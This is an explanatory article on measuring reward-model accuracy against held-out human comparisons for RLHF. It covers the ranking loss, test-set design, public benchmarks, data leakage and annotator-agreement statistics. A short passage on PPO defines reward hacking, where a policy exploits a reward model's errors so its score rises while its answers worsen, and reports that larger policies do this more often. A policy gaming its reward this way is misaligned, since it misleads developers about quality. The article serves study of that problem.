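# Reward-model accuracy on held-out human comparisons: how to measure it, what annotator agreement says about its limits, and whether it predicts language-model quality

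## What a reward model is and how its accuracy is measured

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number meant to reflect how much people would like the response. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to produce higher-scoring responses. The language model being trained is called the policy.

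Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on a set of comparisons they have set aside. Each comparison consists of a prompt, two responses and a person's judgment of which response is better. Accuracy is the percentage of comparisons in which the reward model gives the preferred response the higher score. In its 2023 paper on the Llama 2 language models, Meta treated this percentage as a guide to how good the finished chatbot would be.

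RLHF comes late in a language model's training. A developer first trains the model to predict the next word across a huge body of text, then fine-tunes it on examples of good answers, after which it can hold a conversation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes two further steps. The developer collects comparisons to train a reward model, then optimizes the language model against the reward model's scores.

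### How people compare responses

Developers could ask annotators, the people who judge comparisons, to write ideal answers instead, but comparing is easier. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that qualities such as tone, politeness and creativity also have no single correct version to write down. Their running example comes from PRISM, a collection of human feedback on many language models. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, so the user should check a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer, but the comparison records only that choice, not whether the correct name, the caveat or the fuller sentence decided it.

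*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes Meta's more structured procedure. Annotators wrote a prompt and then had to choose between two responses, drawn from two variants of the model at varying temperatures (temperature controls how random the output is). They also rated the chosen response as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". Meta gave annotators separate instructions for helpfulness and safety, and eventually trained separate reward models for the two, because a helpful answer to a dangerous request is unsafe.

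The company gathered about 1.4 million comparisons this way, in weekly batches. It kept needing new ones because each improvement to the chat model changed its responses, and a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on responses unlike those it was trained on.

### How the comparisons train a reward model

A reward model is usually a language model whose final layer, which predicts the next word, has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. Touvron and colleagues started theirs from checkpoints of the chat model so that both would contain the same knowledge. A reward model that lacked facts the chat model had might give higher scores to fabricated answers.

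No annotator ever supplies the number, though. Annotators supply choices, and something has to connect choices to scores. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a positive strength *p*, and sets the chance that a judge prefers response A to response B at A's share of the total, *p*<sub>A</sub> / (*p*<sub>A</sub> + *p*<sub>B</sub>). If each strength is written as *e* raised to a score *r*, which can then be any number, positive or negative, the formula becomes

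$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose a reward model gives response A a score of 1.2 and response B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is 0.69. Under the Bradley-Terry assumption, about 69 of every 100 annotators would choose A over B.

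Training adjusts the reward model so that it assigns high probability to the choices annotators actually made. For each comparison the training program computes a ranking loss, a penalty to reduce:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

If the annotator chose A, the loss in the example is −log 0.69, or 0.37 (with natural logarithms). If the annotator chose B, it is −log 0.31, or 1.17. Equal scores would give a loss of log 2 either way, which also rounds to 0.69 but is unrelated to the probability above. Each training step then raises the chosen response's score relative to the other's, in proportion to the probability that the model had given to the other outcome. That weight is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 0.69 if the annotator chose B.

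The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same 0.69, so a score of 1.2 means nothing on its own. Liu and colleagues describe the simplest form of the procedure as logistic regression on the differences between two responses' features, and note that comparisons can reveal only relative rewards. Because both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, the data also do not determine how an answer to one prompt should score against an answer to another.

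This basic loss ignores strength ratings. Meta added them by subtracting a margin from the score difference. The margin was larger for pairs rated as clearly different, so the model had to separate their scores by more to reach the same loss. Lambert notes that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3, after its benefit shrank at larger scale.

### How the scores filter or train a policy

The simplest way to use a trained reward model is best-of-*n* sampling, which doesn't change the policy. The policy writes *n* responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Touvron and colleagues plotted the highest and median scores for up to 100 responses per prompt. The highest score kept rising with more responses while the median stayed flat, and they interpreted the gap as the potential gain from choosing the best response. Because the reward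 model's own scores measure this gain, people will like the selected responses better only if the reward model is right about the responses it scores highest.

A developer can also fine-tune the policy on the highest-scoring responses, a method called rejection sampling fine-tuning. The policy learns to produce on the first attempt the kind of response it previously produced only once in many attempts. Meta used only this method until the fourth version of its RLHF-trained chat model.

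After that it added proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that changes the policy in many small steps. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. PPO then raises the probability of the words in responses that scored better than expected and lowers it for those that scored worse, with a limit on how far one update can move the policy. It belongs to the family of policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy's parameters directly in whatever direction increases expected reward. The full objective for a policy π is

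$$\text{average reward} \; - \; \beta \cdot D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The second term is a penalty. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, *D*<sub>KL</sub>, measures how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved from that of a reference model π<sub>ref</sub>, typically the policy before RLHF. The developer chooses the number β, which sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty is there because reward models make mistakes. Without it, a policy can drift towards odd responses that the reward model overrates, so its score rises while its answers get worse. This failure is called reward hacking. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (NVIDIA, 2026) reports that larger and more capable policies exploit weaknesses in the reward model more often, particularly when the reward model is smaller or weaker than the policy.

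RLHF now shares the last phase of training with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check supplies the reward, for example by running code against tests. Reward models are still used for tasks that such checks handle badly, especially open-ended conversation. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), which covers NVIDIA's latest models, describes a training stage in which either a verifier or a reward model scores each response, depending on the task. NVIDIA also trains a separate chat specialist, mainly through RLHF, and later transfers its abilities to the Super model. NVIDIA's reward models are now generative, meaning that they write out an assessment of two responses before scoring them. The RLHF data in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) still include human comparisons, from NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 collection and from votes on Arena, a site where users compare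 anonymous models. In the experiments in *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), improvement on open-ended tasks required a reward model, while training with a verifier levelled off regardless of the prompts used.

### Accuracy, and why 50% is chance

To measure accuracy, a developer keeps some comparisons out of the reward model's training and uses them only for scoring. This is the held-out test set. For *N* such comparisons,

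$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of comparisons with } r_{\text{preferred}} > r_{\text{rejected}}}{N}.$$

In the worked example, the reward model is right if the annotator chose A and wrong if the annotator chose B. The size of the score difference does not affect accuracy, so a difference of 0.8 counts the same as one of 0.01 or 10. Multiplying every score by ten would leave accuracy unchanged but alter the ranking loss a good deal. The same definition works for a generative reward model, provided that its assessment ends in a ranking of the two responses.

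Each comparison has two possible winners, so a model whose scores are unrelated to annotators' preferences would pick the annotator's choice about 50% of the time. Meta's helpfulness reward model reached 63.2% on the company's helpfulness test set, about 13 points above chance, and its safety reward model reached 64.5% on the safety test set. GPT-4, asked to choose the better of the two answers, scored 58.6% and 58.1% on those test sets.

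Accuracy can also fall below 50%, meaning that the model disagrees with annotators more often than it agrees. SteamSHP-XL, a public reward model that Touvron and colleagues used as a baseline, scored 43.8% on Meta's safety test set and 34.2% on a set of harmlessness comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. Reversing all its choices would have raised the second score to 65.8%. A likely explanation is that it scored compliant answers higher where annotators preferred refusals. The same conflict led Meta to train two reward models.

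### The claims in the Llama 2 paper

A developer choosing a reward model wants to know how good the policy will be after training with it. Finding out directly means running the training and having people judge the results. Lambert puts the cost of good human data at hundreds of thousands of dollars or even millions, and reports that single experiments in research on scaling reinforcement learning can take 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. The reinforcement-learning stage of one open model, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, occupied 200 GPUs for four weeks. These compute figures cover reinforcement learning on language models in general, and an RLHF run can be much smaller, but few developers could afford to train and evaluate a policy for each of ten candidate reward models. Measuring a candidate's accuracy on 1,000 held-out comparisons takes 2,000 scores and no new human work. If the candidates' order by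 accuracy matched the order of the policies trained with them, the accuracy test could replace most of the training runs and human evaluations.

Meta's paper calls reward-model accuracy "one of the most important proxies" for the final performance of Llama 2-Chat, the chat version of Llama 2. It also says that accuracy on pairs of clearly different responses "matters the most" for improving that performance, and that annotators agree with one another more often on such pairs than on pairs of similar responses.

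Touvron and colleagues argue that a better reward model should translate directly into a better chat model, "everything else being equal", because the reward model's ranking task "has no ambiguity", whereas how to evaluate a chatbot is an open research question. The scoring rule is unambiguous, but the labels are less so. A few lines earlier, the same paper attributes lower accuracy on similar pairs partly to the subjectivity of annotators. The condition that everything else be equal is also hard to meet. Between successive versions of Llama 2-Chat, Meta changed the reward model, but it also collected more prompts, widened the pool of responses for rejection sampling and eventually added PPO, so we cannot tell from the progress between versions how much of the gain came from reward-model accuracy.

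The paper states the other two claims without an experiment that varies only the accuracy on distinct pairs and without a figure for agreement. Both claims depend on what "distinct" means. The paper sorts its test comparisons by strength rating and finds higher accuracy where the rating is stronger, but each rating comes from the annotator who chose the winner. A pair counts as distinct because one person felt strongly about it, and a second person might not.

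## Building a test set of held-out human comparisons

Touvron and colleagues report that Meta's helpfulness reward model scored 63.2% on the company's own helpfulness comparisons, 72.0% on Anthropic's, and 80.0% on a public collection called Stanford Human Preferences. An accuracy figure therefore depends on the test set as well as the model.

### Prompts and responses

Prompts should resemble the ones the policy will receive. A developer can pay annotators to write them, as Meta did, or sample them from real users' conversations. User prompts are closer to actual use, but they need screening for personal information and contain near-duplicates of popular requests. Annotators can write rare kinds of prompts on request, such as attempts to obtain dangerous instructions, but they will only write what they think of.

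Existing benchmarks supply free prompts, often with checked answers. But if the developer later evaluates the finished policy on the same benchmarks, reward-model accuracy and policy quality may appear to match only because the prompts are the same. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to most earlier reward-model benchmarks. They collected new user prompts for their own benchmark.

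The best source of test responses for a developer about to train a policy is that policy. During RLHF the reward model has to rank several answers by one model to the same prompt, and these can be very alike. Responses from a strong model and a weak one are easier to rank because they differ in many more ways. A public benchmark needs responses from many models instead, because it has to be fair to reward models built on any language model. Malik and colleagues had reward models score eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. Reward models built on a given model family ranked that family's answers somewhat higher than other reward models did. If one family wrote all the good responses in a test set, reward models from that family would have an unfair advantage. When both responses come from the same policy, most of this bias should cancel out.

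The builder can also create the worse response deliberately, for example by telling a model to insert a factual error. This guarantees that the responses differ in a known way. But Malik and colleagues found that reward models were worse at detecting errors that models had made unprompted than planted ones, so a test set made only of planted errors will probably overstate reward models' accuracy.

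### Who judges, and how often

Hired annotators can apply a developer's written guidelines. Users who vote on answers to their own questions know what they wanted, but they follow no common standard and may be unable to check a technical answer. Some subjects need specialists. *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for counselling conversations, had three licensed practitioners of cognitive behavioural therapy judge a sample of 200 pairs. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), which covers long research reports, uses labels from language-model judges that people then verify. This saves many hours of reading, but a reward model that shares the judges' preferences will score well even if people don't share them. The benchmark excludes its two main judge models from testing, so they aren't scored against their own labels, but other models can still benefit from sharing their preferences.

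Suppose a developer can pay for 3,000 judgments. Collecting one per pair covers 3,000 pairs and gives a more precise accuracy figure. Collecting three per pair covers only 1,000 pairs, but the labels are more reliable and show which pairs people disagree about. With only one judgment per pair, when the reward model and the annotator disagree, nobody can tell whether the model made a mistake or the annotator made an unusual choice. A sensible compromise is to collect one judgment for every pair, then have a second annotator judge a random sample without seeing the first answers.

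The sample has to be large enough to estimate agreement precisely. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) reports agreement of about 80% from a double-blind check on 5% of its 1,331 pairs, but with only about 67 pairs checked, the true figure could easily be 70% or 90%. In *PRMB*'s sample, all three practitioners chose the same response in 84% of pairs. They may have found these pairs unusually easy to judge, because the benchmark always treats the original counsellor's reply as better and a language model's reply as worse.

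The developer must also decide whether annotators may call a tie. Some annotators will use ties to save effort, and analysts usually drop tied pairs because accuracy requires a winner. But if ties are not allowed, an annotator who sees no difference has to pick at random, and no reward model can predict a random pick. Meta's forced choice with a strength rating is more flexible, because annotators choose a winner for every pair but can rate doubtful choices "negligibly better / unsure". An analyst can then report results with and without those pairs.

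### Splitting the comparisons

The easiest way to split a collection is to shuffle the comparisons and set some aside. But when several comparisons share a prompt, the training set can contain information about the test answers. For example, if annotators ranked response A above B and B above C, and both comparisons go into training, together they imply the answer to a test comparison of A with C. Long conversations cause a similar problem if annotators compare responses at every turn, because later comparisons contain the text of earlier ones.

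Splitting by prompt solves this. All comparisons that share a prompt go on the same side of the split, along with those that use close copies of the prompt or come from other turns of the same conversation. Any test set should be split at least this carefully.

A stricter split is by annotator, where the developer holds out every judgment made by certain people to test whether the reward model has learned preferences that carry over to others. Each member of a small in-house team may contribute thousands of judgments, so without this split a reward model can score well by learning one person's preference for bullet points.

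To split by date, developers train the reward model on comparisons made before a chosen day and test it on later ones. This split comes closest to how they use reward models, because the next policy produces its responses after the training comparisons were collected. A split by annotator instead tests accuracy on new annotators' judgments, so a developer with enough data can hold out a separate test set for each split.

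### Meta's weekly test sets

Meta's procedure partly resembles a split by date. The company held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch of reward-modelling annotations and pooled them into two test sets, Meta Helpfulness and Meta Safety. Annotators compared responses from the latest chat models, so each new batch brought the test sets closer to the output of the policy that Meta was about to train.

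The held-out comparisons in a batch come from the same period and the same model variants as the rest of the batch, which Meta used for training. They show how accurate a reward model is once it has been retrained on the current policy's responses, but less about how accurate it will be as the policy changes during RLHF. A developer can measure that without collecting more comparisons by testing the existing reward model on each new batch before training on any of it.

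But pooling can hide a decline in accuracy. The combined test sets include responses from early, weaker versions of the chat model, so a reward model could keep the same average while getting worse on the newest responses. Reporting accuracy for each batch would reveal this.

### Three public benchmarks

An in-house test set suits the developer's own policy model and doesn't help other developers. Public benchmarks let developers compare reward models on the same questions, and their builders have designed them quite differently.

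Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, introduced RewardBench. They noted that accuracy on older preference test sets tops out at between 60% and 70%, because annotators disagree. They wanted pairs in which one response is better for a reason that someone can check, such as a bug or a false statement. The benchmark has 2,985 pairs in four sections:

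- **Chat (358 pairs)** mostly sets a strong model against a much weaker one. In one subset, GPT-4 Turbo faces Alpaca 7B. In another, the two models write answers of nearly equal average length, so a preference for long answers won't help.
- **Chat Hard (456)** consists largely of trick pairs. The worse response may be a fluent answer to a slightly different question.
- **Safety (740)** rewards refusals of dangerous requests, but also includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as questions about violence in a fictional story. There the refusal is the worse response.
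- **Reasoning (1,431)** pairs working code with buggy code in six programming languages, and reference solutions to mathematics problems with a model's wrong ones.

The builders checked pairs by hand. Their instructions were not to skip a pair because it was hard, since that would make the benchmark artificially easy, and to throw out pairs in which both answers were wrong. They discarded about 10% of the material from MT Bench, a set of chat questions on which GPT-4 had already graded many models' answers. Some errors still got through. In one example that Lambert and colleagues print as accepted, the question is how many times "Amazon" appears in a paragraph. The preferred answer is two and the rejected answer is one, but the word appears seven times.

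In the mathematics pairs, people wrote the correct solutions and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so a reward model could get many pairs right by detecting human writing. Lambert and colleagues acknowledge that the formats in the reasoning section may contain such misleading cues.

RewardBench 2 gives the reward model four responses to each prompt. In five of its six subjects, one response is right and three are wrong, and the reward model must score the right one highest. Guessing succeeds 25% of the time, compared with 50% on pairs, which leaves more room between chance and a perfect score. The task also looks more like best-of-*n* sampling. However, the results are not comparable with accuracy on pairs. A reward model that ranks the right response above each wrong one 80% of the time could score anywhere from 40% to 80% on sets of four, depending on how often its mistakes fall on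 the same prompts.

About 70% of the 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users. Malik and colleagues adapted the labelling to each subject. For precise instructions, such as answering without the letter *u*, a program checks whether the response complied. For these prompts, all four responses come from the same model, so that differences in general quality don't obscure differences in compliance. For mathematics, they took the most common answer among many attempts as provisionally correct and then checked every item by hand. For factual questions, they kept an item only if two language models agreed on its labels.

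The sixth subject, Ties, covers questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one. Its scores should also differ more between right and wrong answers than among the right ones, since a strong preference for "red" over "green" would be arbitrary.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, built Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) from two collections. The first has 16,038 votes by 6,120 people on Arena, then called Chatbot Arena. In each vote, a person compared two answers to their own prompt. Frick and colleagues sampled 50,000 of these comparisons so that 20 leading models appeared about equally often, removed personal information and potentially harmful conversations, and drew the final set from the rest. It covers more than 121 languages, and just over half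 of the prompts are in English. They exclude ties when computing accuracy.

The second collection uses no human judges. Frick and colleagues took prompts from five benchmarks with checkable answers, covering general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction-following. They had each of four models answer its assigned prompts 32 times, and marked every response right or wrong automatically. They discarded most prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of a model's answers were right. When fewer than 10% are right, the model may have guessed the correct option after nonsensical reasoning. That left 2,555 prompts, each with 32 responses from a single model. To compute a reward model's accuracy, they drew five pairs per prompt, each with one right and one wrong response. These pairs are close to those a reward model scores in RLHF, because both responses come from one model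 and nobody inserted the errors deliberately.

| Test set | Size | Source of prompts | Responses per prompt | What decides which is better | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's in-house sets | 1,000 comparisons per batch | Annotators | 2 | An annotator's choice | 50% |
| RewardBench | 2,985 pairs | Mostly existing benchmarks | 2 | Known errors and hand checks | 50% |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 prompts | About 70% unreleased user prompts | 4, outside Ties | Programs, language models and hand checks | 25%, outside Ties |
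| PPE, votes | 16,038 pairs | Arena users | 2 | The user's vote | 50% |
| PPE, correctness | 2,555 prompts | Five checkable benchmarks | 32 | Automatic marking | 50% on pairs |

### Preferred or correct?

Replacing a person's preference with a correctness check removes disagreement between annotators. A perfect score becomes possible in principle, and every miss is an error by the reward model unless the marking is wrong. Automatic marking also costs little, and a confident tone or neat layout cannot influence it. But it does make mistakes. Malik and colleagues ran into answers that differed only in rounding or units, and found that even leading language models graded mathematics unreliably.

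A correctness check treats all right answers as equal, so it cannot test whether a reward model scores the clearer or more tactful of two right answers higher. It also excludes open-ended conversation, the main remaining use of reward models, because those answers cannot be marked right or wrong.

A reward model that matches people's votes more often can also be worse at identifying correct answers. *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, a web article by Frick, Li and colleagues, lists results for a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which, as its name suggests, judges answers by length. It matched 59.8% of users' votes on difficult prompts, slightly more than the 59.3% for Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a very large reward model from NVIDIA. But the baseline scored 46% on the correctness pairs and 31% on coding, far below chance. Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, a model trained to resist superficial cues,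 matched fewer votes than the baseline, at 59.1%, but scored 64% on correctness.

Users may prefer a longer answer because they value its detail or because they mistake length for quality, and the votes alone don't show which. Developers have reason to count this preference if they want a policy that people like, but to distrust it if they want reliable code.

The choice of test can change which training data looks best. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compares reward models trained on different public datasets. On RewardBench, the model trained on Infinity-Preference scored 88.1% and the one trained on Arena votes scored 75.0%. On PPE's votes, the Arena-trained model scored higher, by 67.1% to 62.8%. Its training votes came from the same site as PPE's, so the two sets may share users and prompts, which would favour it. But it also scored higher on PPE's correctness collection, by 64.0% to 60.6%,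 so this overlap is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

For most developers, the practical choice is to build both kinds of test and report the results separately. Human comparisons should carry more weight when the policy will be used for open-ended conversation. Experiments are needed to determine how well either kind of test predicts the quality of a trained policy.

### Near-duplicates and leaked test items

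A prompt-level split fails if the developer checks only for exact copies. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, describes the common remedy of searching the training data for any run of eight consecutive words or word fragments that also occurs in a benchmark. The report notes that this search misses paraphrased or translated items.

NVIDIA's procedure in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* catches more overlap because it also compares short passages by their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning). If two texts are close enough in wording or meaning, a language model decides whether one contaminates the other. Both reports compare training data with public benchmarks, but the same tools work on a developer's own collection. It is best to run them before splitting the collection, so that each group of similar prompts stays on one side of the split.

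Leakage of this kind tends to produce higher accuracy on test prompts that have a close match in the training data than on those that don't. This gap doesn't prove leakage, because common prompts may also be easier. A better test is to remove the matches from the training data, retrain the reward model and score it again.

Skywork AI ran such a test after its training data was found to overlap with RewardBench (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024, *Skywork-Reward*). The company had trained two reward models on about 80,000 preference pairs and taken first place on the benchmark. RewardBench's maintainers then told the company that about 5,000 prompts in one source, Magpie Ultra, might overlap with the benchmark. The language model Llama 3.1 405B had generated those prompts, and the maintainers suspected that its training data had included the benchmark's questions. A search found matches for 673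 RewardBench prompts. Two other popular datasets also contained matches, for 800 prompts in Preference 700K and 381 in Nectar.

After Skywork removed the contaminated pairs from Magpie Ultra and retrained, the scores rose from 92.5% to 93.1% for the smaller model and from 93.8% to 94.3% for the larger. Removing every remaining match made almost no further difference. So there is no sign that the overlap had inflated the scores. One likely reason is that only the prompts matched, not the responses, and seeing a question in advance helps much less than seeing which of two particular answers won. Liu and colleagues suggest that the preferences in the removed pairs conflicted with RewardBench's.

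A later discovery suggests another possible explanation. *RM-R1* (2025) reports that in every Magpie Ultra pair in Skywork's data, the rejected response contained a stray formatting marker of the kind that opens a chat turn, and the preferred response did not. These pairs made up roughly 30% of the dataset. A reward model could learn to look for the marker and ignore the answer. If Skywork had measured accuracy on a random held-out slice of its own data, the marker would have predicted the label there too, and a search for duplicate prompts would not have found the problem. A simple classifier that sees only length, formatting and a few common tokens can expose such a shortcut. If it does much better than chance, the test set contains one.

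Leakage can also come from the language model on which a developer builds the reward model. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) prompted four public base models with a few solved benchmark questions and let them continue the text. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including reference solutions that were not in the prompt, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1%. RewardBench's code pairs derive from HumanEval. The Baidu model also reproduced 34.6% of GPQA, the source of PPE's science questions, but none of the sampled problems from MATH, the source of PPE's mathematics questions. A reward model built on such a base model might recognize the reference solution without being able to judge code, though the experiment did not test reward models.

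A fresh or secret test set is the surest protection. HREF, a benchmark described in *EnGRICH* (2026), has a hidden evaluation set as well as public comparisons. Frick and colleagues say they can replace PPE's votes with newer ones at any time.

### Old responses and missing pairs

Replacing the votes also keeps the test set from going out of date. RewardBench's chat section uses responses from models released in 2023 or earlier, which often differ obviously in quality. In the original paper, the reward model FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 scored 99.4% on Chat and 65.1% on Chat Hard. When many reward models score near the top of a section, their scores no longer help anyone choose between them. The newest responses in RewardBench 2 come from models released in late 2024, so by the end of 2026 all three benchmarks test reward models on text from models well behind current policies. A developer can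 check for this by having annotators compare a few hundred responses from the current policy. If a reward model does much worse on those than on the benchmark, the benchmark is probably out of date for that policy.

Missing pairs are harder to notice because the finished test set contains no trace of them. Malik and colleagues dropped about 30% of their factual items when GPT-4o and Claude disagreed on the labels. They also left out some categories of request where people disagree about how a model should behave. Both decisions make the remaining labels more trustworthy, but they can also raise a reward model's average score by removing cases it might get wrong. *DeepResearch RewardBench* instead excludes pairs whose scores differ by more than 10 points out of 100, to keep the test difficult.

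The reason for excluding comparisons matters as much as the number excluded. For Meta's safety data, annotators chose between two responses and labelled each as safe or unsafe. Meta left out every comparison in which the annotator preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, because it believed that people would also prefer the safer response. In the remaining data, the preferred response was safe and the other unsafe in 18% of comparisons, both were safe in 47%, and both were unsafe in 35%. Those percentages can't be used to tell how often annotators contradicted Meta's assumption, because Meta had already removed the contradictions. A developer who kept excluded pairs in a separate file, with the reason for each exclusion, could count them and also score the reward model on them.

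## Measuring how often annotators agree

Whether 63.2% is a good score for Meta's helpfulness reward model depends partly on how often a second annotator would agree with the first. Measuring this requires a second judgment of the same comparisons, but most preference data contain only one judgment per comparison.

### Collecting repeat judgments

At least two annotators independently judge each comparison in a random sample. They should come from the same pool and follow the same instructions as the people who labelled the rest of the data. Each should see the two responses in random order. The agreement rate is how often two annotators judging the same comparison prefer the same response.

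*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes how OpenAI routinely measured agreement while collecting comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Most comparisons went to one annotator, but 10–20% of each person's questions came from a shared pool. The researchers also judged some comparisons themselves. Working separately, they agreed with one another on roughly 65% to 80%, depending on difficulty. After discussing the comparisons, they agreed on about 95%, so a rate measured after discussion is a poor measure of independent agreement.

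Seeing a model's judgment can also influence annotators. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) used the 80 MT-Bench questions and showed annotators GPT-4's judgment whenever it differed from theirs. The annotators were willing to change their choice in 34% of those cases. An agreement rate should use the choices people made before seeing any other judgment.

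The developer should also store every judgment separately, with an anonymous code for the person who made it. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, wanted to compare groups of annotators but had to reject two of four datasets. PRISM was unsuitable because only one person judged each conversation, and NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 because its public release gave combined scores without identifying the annotators.

### Deciding what to do with ties

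Suppose two annotators judge 100 comparisons and may call a tie. They pick the same winner on 50, pick opposite winners on 10, and both call a tie on 10. On the other 30, one picks a winner and the other calls a tie. If a tie counts as a third possible answer, they agree on 60%. If the analyst drops every comparison with a tie, they agree on 50 out of 60, or 83%. If a tie counts as agreement with any answer, they agree on 90%.

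The treatment of ties also changes agreement rates in real data. Zheng and colleagues' annotators, mostly graduate students, agreed 63% of the time on first-turn answers in MT-Bench when ties counted as a third option, and 81% when ties were left out. Leaving out ties also raised chance agreement from 33% to 50% and reduced the number of votes from 721 to 479. The most lenient rule, which counts a tie as agreement with any verdict, can hide most disagreement. In *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025), two language models judged generated interviews, and this rule raised their agreement on one set from 30.5% to 86.5%.

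Annotators also differ in how often they call a tie. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), which covers expert judgments of aesthetic quality, reports that annotators' tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%. Those who called more ties agreed less with the group.

For a reward-model test set, the developer should treat ties the same way when measuring agreement as when measuring accuracy. The agreement rate therefore comes either from forced choices or from comparisons on which both annotators picked a winner. In the second case, the developer should report how many comparisons were excluded.

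### Calculating the agreement rate

Suppose 70% of the annotators in a pool prefer response A in a particular comparison and 30% prefer B. Two annotators drawn at random both choose A with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and both choose B with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. They agree 58% of the time. If a share *p* of the pool prefers the first response,

$$\text{expected agreement} = p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

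Agreement is 50% when the annotator pool splits evenly, 52% when it splits 60–40 and 82% when it splits 90–10. The agreement rate can therefore be close to chance even when a fairly clear majority prefers one response.

A test set's agreement rate is the average over its comparisons, so very different test sets can have the same rate. Agreement would be 58% if every comparison split 70–30. It would also be 58% if 16% of comparisons were unanimous and the rest split evenly. The best possible reward model would score higher on the first set, but two judgments per comparison are not enough to distinguish the two cases.

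When each comparison has several judgments, the analyst should calculate the share of annotator pairs that agree on each comparison, then average those shares. Zheng and colleagues give the example of three annotators who vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs agrees, so the agreement rate is 1/3. Putting the observed share of 2/3 into the formula would give 5/9, which is too high because the formula allows the same annotator to be drawn twice.

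For *m* comparisons with two judgments each, the standard error of an agreement rate *A* is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{m}}.$$

If annotators agree on 73% of 500 comparisons, the standard error is 2 percentage points and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 69% to 77%. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger if many comparisons share a prompt or a few people made most of the judgments.

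### Cohen's kappa

An agreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing what chance alone would produce. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{A-E}{1-E}.$$

*A* is the observed agreement rate. *E* is the rate at which two annotators would agree by chance if each gave the same mix of answers but ignored the responses. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for agreement below chance.

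When responses appear in random order, each annotator should choose the left-hand one about half the time. Chance agreement is then 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and the formula simplifies to

$$\kappa = \frac{A-0.5}{0.5} = 2A-1.$$

When chance agreement is 50%, kappa is twice the agreement rate minus 1, so 58% agreement gives a kappa of 0.16 and 73% gives 0.46. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) reports figures that match this formula. Two annotators decided whether an assistant should apply a remembered preference in 200 pairs of situations, built so that the preference should be applied in one situation of each pair and not in the other. They agreed 99.25% of the time, with a kappa of 0.985, which equals 2 × 0.9925 − 1.

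A high agreement rate can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two annotators each label 95% of responses safe. They would agree by chance on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of responses, so an agreement rate of 92% gives a kappa of only 0.16.

Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction for chance agreement and works with any number of annotators. *Rating Roulette* (2025) recalculated agreement among MT-Bench's human judges and found a raw rate of 82.7% but an alpha of only 0.478. With two equally common answers, 82.7% agreement would give an alpha of about 0.65. The reported alpha is lower either because one answer was common enough to push chance agreement to 67%, or because the two calculations treated ties differently. *Rating Roulette* also cites 0.8 as the accepted threshold for alpha. With two equally common answers, that would require 90% agreement,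 which annotators rarely reach on open-ended responses.

NVIDIA's data sets use a weighted kappa because their annotators give ratings on a scale. It counts large differences more heavily than small ones:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}.$$

*O*<sub>ij</sub> is how often one annotator answers *i* and the other *j*, and *E*<sub>ij</sub> is how often that would happen by chance. No formula converts the resulting statistic into an agreement rate. On a preference scale from −3 to +3, the weighting penalizes answers of −1 and +1 no more than answers of −3 and −1, even though only the first pair of answers disagrees about which response is better.

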